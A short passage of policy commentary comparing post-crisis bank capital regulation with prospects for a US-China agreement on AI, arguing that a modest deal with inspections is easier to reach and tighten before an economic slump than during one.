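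But the regulators were responding to a slump that weak banks had caused, and they still gave banks until 2019 to comply fully, partly to avoid hurting the recovery. They had also been negotiating common capital rules since the 1980s. On AI, the United States and China have so far taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. If the two countries had a modest agreement with working inspections before a slump, they could tighten it, as the bank regulators did. Negotiating a first agreement while both were losing jobs would be much harder.
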